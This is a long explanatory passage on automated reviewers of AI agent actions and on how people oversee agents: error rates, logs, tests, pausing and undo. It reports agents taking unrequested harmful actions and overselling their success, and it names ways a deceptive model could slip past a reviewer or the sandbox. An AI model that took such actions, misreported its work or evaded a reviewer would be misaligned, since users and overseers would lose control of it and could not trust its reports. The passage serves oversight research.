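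A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

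Users in this comparison chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. People who follow that advice use manual approval for work in which a mistake does serious damage, which makes manual approval look worse. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, since auto mode suits long tasks and a longer session has more chances to go wrong.

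The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 24 of which involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If the systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions in total but only 381 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions or how often its systems flagged each kind.

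The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much harm auto mode prevents. It is some evidence that auto mode does not greatly increase serious harm, since a large increase would probably have shown up despite these biases.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. It relies more heavily on a sandbox. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox, and the reviewer reviews only requests to go beyond it, for instance to use the internet or edit a file elsewhere on the computer.

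*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it had to stop and ask only three times.

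In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and missed the other 9.7%. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%, but OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones, so these rates can't be used to judge which reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer allowed 99.1% of the requests that real users had approved. Refusing the remaining 0.9% was not necessarily wrong, because users sometimes approve things they should have refused.

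The Codex reviewer also reads more than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, it usually receives the assistant's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It would therefore be more likely to notice the airline's condition on the refund, but the assistant's explanations and any planted text could also influence it. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products against the same planted instructions. Each product used its own company's models, so the results cannot show whether it is better for a reviewer to read more.

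Codex stops sooner than Claude Code, ending its turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can then approve one retry of a refused action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again if its policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

### From option to default

Users originally had to choose auto mode. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on November 12, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The exceptions include runs started by a script and organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

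On October 22, Anthropic announced that, the following week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same individual and team plans. Anthropic's release notes show that it had made the change in Claude Science, its product for researchers, a day earlier. Claude's browser extension uses the same mechanism, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

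Automated review now covers people who use Claude for email, documents and websites, but Anthropic's published error rates come from programming. Emails are harder to take back than code changes, and ordinary correspondence has fewer clear signs of danger than a command that deletes a database.

Fixed limits partly make up for this. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* requires the user's explicit permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive information into a website, whichever mode the user has chosen. It also bars Claude from making purchases or permanently deleting files. The automated reviewer therefore cannot authorize several of the most consequential browser actions on its own.

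OpenAI has been more cautious about the default. It still recommends that users start by approving requests themselves, and they have to turn on Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. But in October, OpenAI stopped counting Auto-review against the usage limits of people signed in with a ChatGPT account, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI四连更！API最高档付费砍半，Auto-review全面免费* (2026).

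### Should a model approve actions for the user?

The case for automated review depends on what it replaces, and many users had already turned off permission checks or were approving nearly everything. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that auto mode is not entirely safe but is a lot safer than skipping permissions, and that clicking "yes" without thinking is not safe either. Automated review is also not subject to fatigue as a session goes on.

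The argument is much weaker for a user who reads every request carefully. Anthropic wrote in March that such a user would arguably be worse off with auto mode. The August experiment does not refute this, because it measured how testers behaved on average, not how well a careful person can do.

**The user learns less.** Approval requests slow users down, but they also show them what the assistant is about to do. With automated review, users hear about the few actions the reviewer blocked and have to look for the rest. Anthropic also designed auto mode to encourage Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them, so users have fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding.

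Someone who approves requests without reading them learns little from them, so this loss falls mainly on attentive users. But those users also refuse many harmless actions because they would prefer something else, and an automated reviewer does not replace that because it checks for danger. It can stop an assistant from giving a colleague full administrative control when the user asked for read-only access to billing, but it would not block an afternoon flight that the user would have rejected for a night train.

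**The rules are hard to inspect.** Michael and Roesner criticised commercial products for relying on a model's judgement that users could not easily examine. Claude Code now lets users print and edit the reviewer's rules and see a list of blocked actions. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy with the Codex source code. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, notes that Anthropic has not released the source code of auto mode.

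However, reading the rules does not tell a user exactly what the reviewer will do. The rules are written in ordinary language and a model interprets them, so two people could read the same rule and expect different decisions. The rules are also numerous, and Anthropic's summary of what the reviewer blocks by default has several dozen entries, many about cloud servers and software deployment. Editing the rules is risky too. According to Anthropic, a user who writes a new list of hard rules and leaves out the marker that keeps the defaults will delete the built-in rule against leaking data.

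When a developer uses one of its own models to review its assistant's actions, both models may have learned the same mistaken standard for what is harmless, in which case the reviewer would approve the errors it should catch. The developer also has a commercial reason to prefer a lenient reviewer. Anthropic advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, and every needless block reduces that gain.

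Trębacz and colleagues answer that the two models have different jobs. Training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat an approval request as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. This is a good reason to separate them, but it does not make them independent. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

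Most of the evidence also comes from the companies that sell the products. One exception is Trajectory Labs' test of planted instructions, in which no attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the latest Claude models ran with no reviewer, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The reviewer's effect is clearer in Codex, where Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

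After reading Anthropic's results, Willison concluded that he should look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This restriction would protect the user even when the reviewer is wrong, but an assistant without access to email or a payment card cannot sort out a cancelled flight.

It is probably better for the reviewer to handle routine actions and for the user to keep a few decisions. Anthropic advises users to supervise closely when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. In Claude Code, a user can enforce this with a rule that makes the assistant ask before certain actions, because such rules take effect before the reviewer does. The traveller could leave the searches and the free seat hold to the reviewer, and have the assistant ask before it accepts a refund, cancels a booking or sends anyone a passport number. The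 traveller knows, or can find out, something relevant to these decisions that the reviewer does not know.

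## Keeping the user informed and able to step in

An automated reviewer would probably allow a ticket for tomorrow afternoon, so the traveller would have to notice that it gets them there after the meeting. To do so, they need a readable account of the assistant's work while they can still make changes.

### What overseers do in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. They found four kinds of oversight work, spread over the whole task:

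- Before giving the agent a task, developers control what it can do, for example by listing things it may never delete.
- They then plan the work with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces. Some write the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they want.
- While the agent works, they can watch its log and stop it.
- Afterwards they review the result, run tests and ask for corrections.

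Developers rarely watched the agent live, and those who did mostly glanced at the log. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small enough to check at the end. Developers tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, which they found tiring because they had not written the code. After each correction they felt they had to read everything again, in case the agent had also changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line that went into a larger system, but many used shortcuts, such as judging the work by the agent's plan, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming. Some trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

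The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents now take on longer tasks, which are harder to check at the end. The shortcuts are still useful evidence that busy people will mostly not read an action log.

### Errors that a full log lets through

An action log has to be detailed enough to contain evidence of an error but short enough for someone to read, and these aims conflict. A log of 30 steps, each with an explanation and a screenshot, takes a long time to review, while a five-line summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

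*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The experiments used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that asks users to approve a plan. Its log contains the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first experiment, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any time. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money.

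The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents, and only two participants noticed that.

Reading more carefully would not have exposed every error. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the log, which showed three items added to the basket, but the basket contained only two. Other participants noticed signs of a problem and carried on. One realised that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

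### Shorter displays

For the second experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of the log. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The *citation* display was a short explanation of the answer, with phrases linked to the relevant screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked off the ones the agent had met, and included the agent's assumptions. Participants judged finished answers, some of them wrong, and could still open the full log.

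| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s | 2.08 |

Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it can show that the agent visited the right page but not that it misread a price there. The specification directed attention to the answer instead. But some participants found it hard to connect the specification with what the agent had done, and they went back to the full log more often than with the other displays.

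Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants ranked the full log last for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well each supported checking put it first.

The third experiment combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption opened the matching part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this display for four and the ordinary log for the other four.

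Participants' accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new display, or from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers.

It did seem to save time. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary log, though the 95% interval is consistent with no difference. More worryingly, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log.

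The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside that requirement. A product that generated the ticks automatically would have the same weakness and add errors of its own.

Participants could also open a browser and redo the task themselves, and many did, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Few people would make that effort at home. At most, the experiment supports the claim that a well-organised log helps people find errors they would have found anyway.

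### Errors that pass the tests

Developers who rely on passing tests have a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the provided tests in two, and contained a *silent defect*, an error that the tests did not reveal, in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

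They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants had not simply stopped checking. In one task, the program was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task:

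| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was checking something irrelevant, so a general warning to "review the result carefully" would probably achieve little. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems should make clear what passing the tests establishes and which requirements the tests don't cover.

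Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but beginners were not correspondingly less confident. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, people who delegate a task because they don't know how to do it are the least able to notice that it went wrong.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were far easier to find than others, although the gap remained after adjusting for the tasks. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%). The result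 is therefore only weak evidence that one success restores misplaced trust.

Learning about missed errors may have a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They had fixed 28% of the silent defects in those tasks, and they fixed 51% in the next round. Practice could also explain the improvement.

### Pausing, redirecting and taking over

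Depending on the product, a user who notices a problem can pause the assistant, give it a new instruction or do the next step themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents they reviewed at the end of 2025 let users stop them, but some lacked finer controls. Two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, gave users no way to take part during a task.

Pausing the assistant prevents further actions but does not undo a payment it has already sent. A pause also helps only if the assistant saves its work, so that the user can review the work and let the assistant continue.

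Redirecting an agent can be difficult. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that an agent often did not get back on track after a correction, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. Starting again is fairly safe when the agent has only produced text, but an assistant that has already bought a ticket might buy another one on the second run.

*Revisable by Design* proposes a method for changing course without starting again. When the user sends a new instruction, the agent proceeds as follows:

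1. It looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and that it cannot exactly undo.
2. It goes back to the point just before that action, and undoes or makes up for what it did afterwards.
3. It plans the remaining work from there.

The total loss from a change is what it takes to make up for earlier actions plus the value of the abandoned work. Under the paper's assumptions, going back further than necessary can only increase both, so the earliest conflict is the best place to return to.

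Suppose the assistant has searched for flights, bought a ticket and moved the client meeting when the traveller writes, "I'd rather take the night train." The searches do no harm, so buying the ticket is the first action that conflicts with the new request. The assistant pays a fee to cancel the ticket, returns the meeting to its original time and looks for trains.

In simulated tasks, including travel arrangements, this method produced results about as good as a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But each simulated tool was labeled as reversible or not, and real tools often have no reliable label. The published procedure also reverses every later action, including any the user would have kept.

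The user also needs time to understand the situation before they can take control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover, how long they take to gain competent control, what information they receive, and what the agent does in the meantime. A traveller in a queue might press "take over" within seconds but need two minutes to find out which seat the assistant is holding. If the assistant keeps working meanwhile, it may buy the wrong seat, so it should pause as soon as the user asks to take over.

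### How often people step in

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how users' oversight of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the next time it stops.

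Anthropic thinks that, with experience, people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten. An interruption rate also doesn't measure whether people interrupted the right turns. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so most of these were ordinary steering.

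The data also come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval by default. New users had little reason to interrupt an agent that was already pausing for their approval. Since Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, many new users have started without most of those requests, and nobody has yet published figures on whether they interrupt more.

The assistant can also involve the user by stopping to ask a question. In Anthropic's data, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had agreed to share publicly. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. These developers work on public open-source projects and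 chose to record their sessions, so they may not be typical. The two studies may also have counted questions differently.

Users in these sessions objected to the result, reported a failure or asked for a correction after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent while it was working. One reason may be that the median turn lasted only about 20 seconds. When an assistant sends emails and cancels room bookings, users can correct its work afterwards only if those actions can be undone.

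### Version history, drafts and delays

The surest way to make an action reversible is to prepare before taking it. *Version history* keeps earlier copies of a file so that the user can return to one. Waghmare and Sufi showed that restoring an old copy can erase a colleague's later work, and they tested two safer methods. In the first, the software restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. This protects a colleague's later changes but leaves the agent's mistake in place when there are any. In the second, the software compares the saved copy with the later changes and removes only the agent's edit. This preserved both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to sort out overlapping edits.

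Backups do little to reduce approval requests, at least in the recorded tasks that Waghmare and Sufi replayed. Simulated backups removed only one of the 1,904 pauses in runs without an attack, because hardly any of those pauses concerned private file changes that a backup could undo.

A *draft* separates preparing an action from carrying it out. For example, the assistant writes an email apologizing to a client for a delay, and the user reads it and presses "send". The drawback is that nothing is sent until the user returns. If the client is waiting to hear about the delay, leaving the email unsent also does harm.

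With *delayed execution*, the assistant announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless the user objects. Many email programs wait a few seconds before sending a message. An assistant could wait ten minutes before emailing the client, giving the traveller time to rewrite the message or phone instead. But silence may only mean that the traveller is asleep or in a security check, so it is poor evidence of consent. Delayed execution is therefore reasonable for emailing an apology to a client, but not for sending a passport scan.

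The assistant can also leave irreversible steps until late, when the user is less likely to change the plan, as *Revisable by Design* recommends. In the flight example, the assistant would hold a seat and settle the question about the meeting before acting on the refund or the hotel.

### Compensating for what cannot be undone

In the 1980s, database researchers developed the idea of *compensating actions* for long transactions. Each step has a matching action that makes up for it, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. STRATUS keeps a list of its actions, which a separate "undo agent" uses to reverse the changes.

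Few agents can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. To make an action reversible, the agent has to record the necessary details when it acts. An entry such as "moved the client meeting" is enough for a reader, but to move the meeting back, the software needs the old time, the list of people invited and the ID of the calendar entry.

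The actions in the cancelled-flight example, apart from the two searches, fall into three groups:

| Group | Action | What recovery involves |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Hold a seat | Release it, or let it lapse after 24 hours |
| | Delete the old booking emails | Restore them from the bin within 30 days |
| Can only be compensated | Buy a new ticket | Cancel it and pay the fee |
| | Move the client meeting | Move it back and notify everyone again |
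| | Email the client | Send a correction |
| Cannot be reversed | Accept the refund | The free rebooking is gone, unless the airline makes an exception |
| | Cancel the hotel room | The money is lost, and the room may be too |
| | Email the passport details | Nobody can make the travel agent forget them |

The email to the client could belong in either of the last two groups. *Revisable by Design* treats a sent email as something a correction can make up for, while Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate disclosure to an outsider as irreversible. Which view fits better depends on the email's contents. A second email can correct a wrong arrival time but cannot withdraw a remark that the traveller is thinking of leaving the company.

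An action can also move from one group to another over time. The deleted emails disappear after 30 days, and an airline may stop accepting cancellations at a certain hour. Compensation can also fail. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a refund or delete command will not necessarily deal with all the consequences just because it exists.

### What a progress report should contain

Since most people will not read a long log, the assistant's own report has to carry the information they need. A useful report would cover four things:

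- **What changed.** It should list effects on the world, such as a purchase or a moved meeting, and leave the searches in the log. The software should take these from the recorded tool calls and check the actual result, since in the pizza task the log and the basket disagreed. An agent's own account can also be too favourable. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions.
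- **What the assistant assumed.** Participants in the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues particularly liked seeing assumptions, and some wanted to edit them and have the agent redo the work.
- **What it did not check.** "I looked for the hotel's late-arrival rules and could not find them" means something different from "I did not look". Participants asked for this kind of distinction, and it also makes clear how little a passing test may prove.
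- **What the user can still reverse**, at what cost and until when. This helps someone with little time decide what to look at first.

No study has tested a report with all four parts. The nearest equivalent is the combined display with requirements and assumptions, which made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers. A report should therefore avoid rows of green ticks and state the remaining doubts as prominently as the successes. That display did not include information about what can be reversed, which might help more because it shows the user where checking can still change the outcome.

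For the cancelled flight, a report with invented details might read:

> **Your new flight arrives after the original time of the client meeting. You can cancel the ticket until 20:00 today for 45 euros.** I bought the ticket, for Wednesday at 14:10, for 380 euros. I moved the client meeting from Wednesday to Thursday at 10:00, and the calendar notified four people. I assumed you still want to travel if the meeting moves, and I have not asked whether the client is free on Thursday. I can move the meeting back, but the four people will get a second notice. You still have tonight's hotel room and the airline's offer of free rebooking. I looked for the hotel's late-arrival rules but could not find them.

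Many participants in the first log experiment looked mainly at the final answer, so the assistant states the meeting conflict and the deadline first. A traveller who reads only those two sentences before boarding a bus can still cancel the ticket and take the night train.
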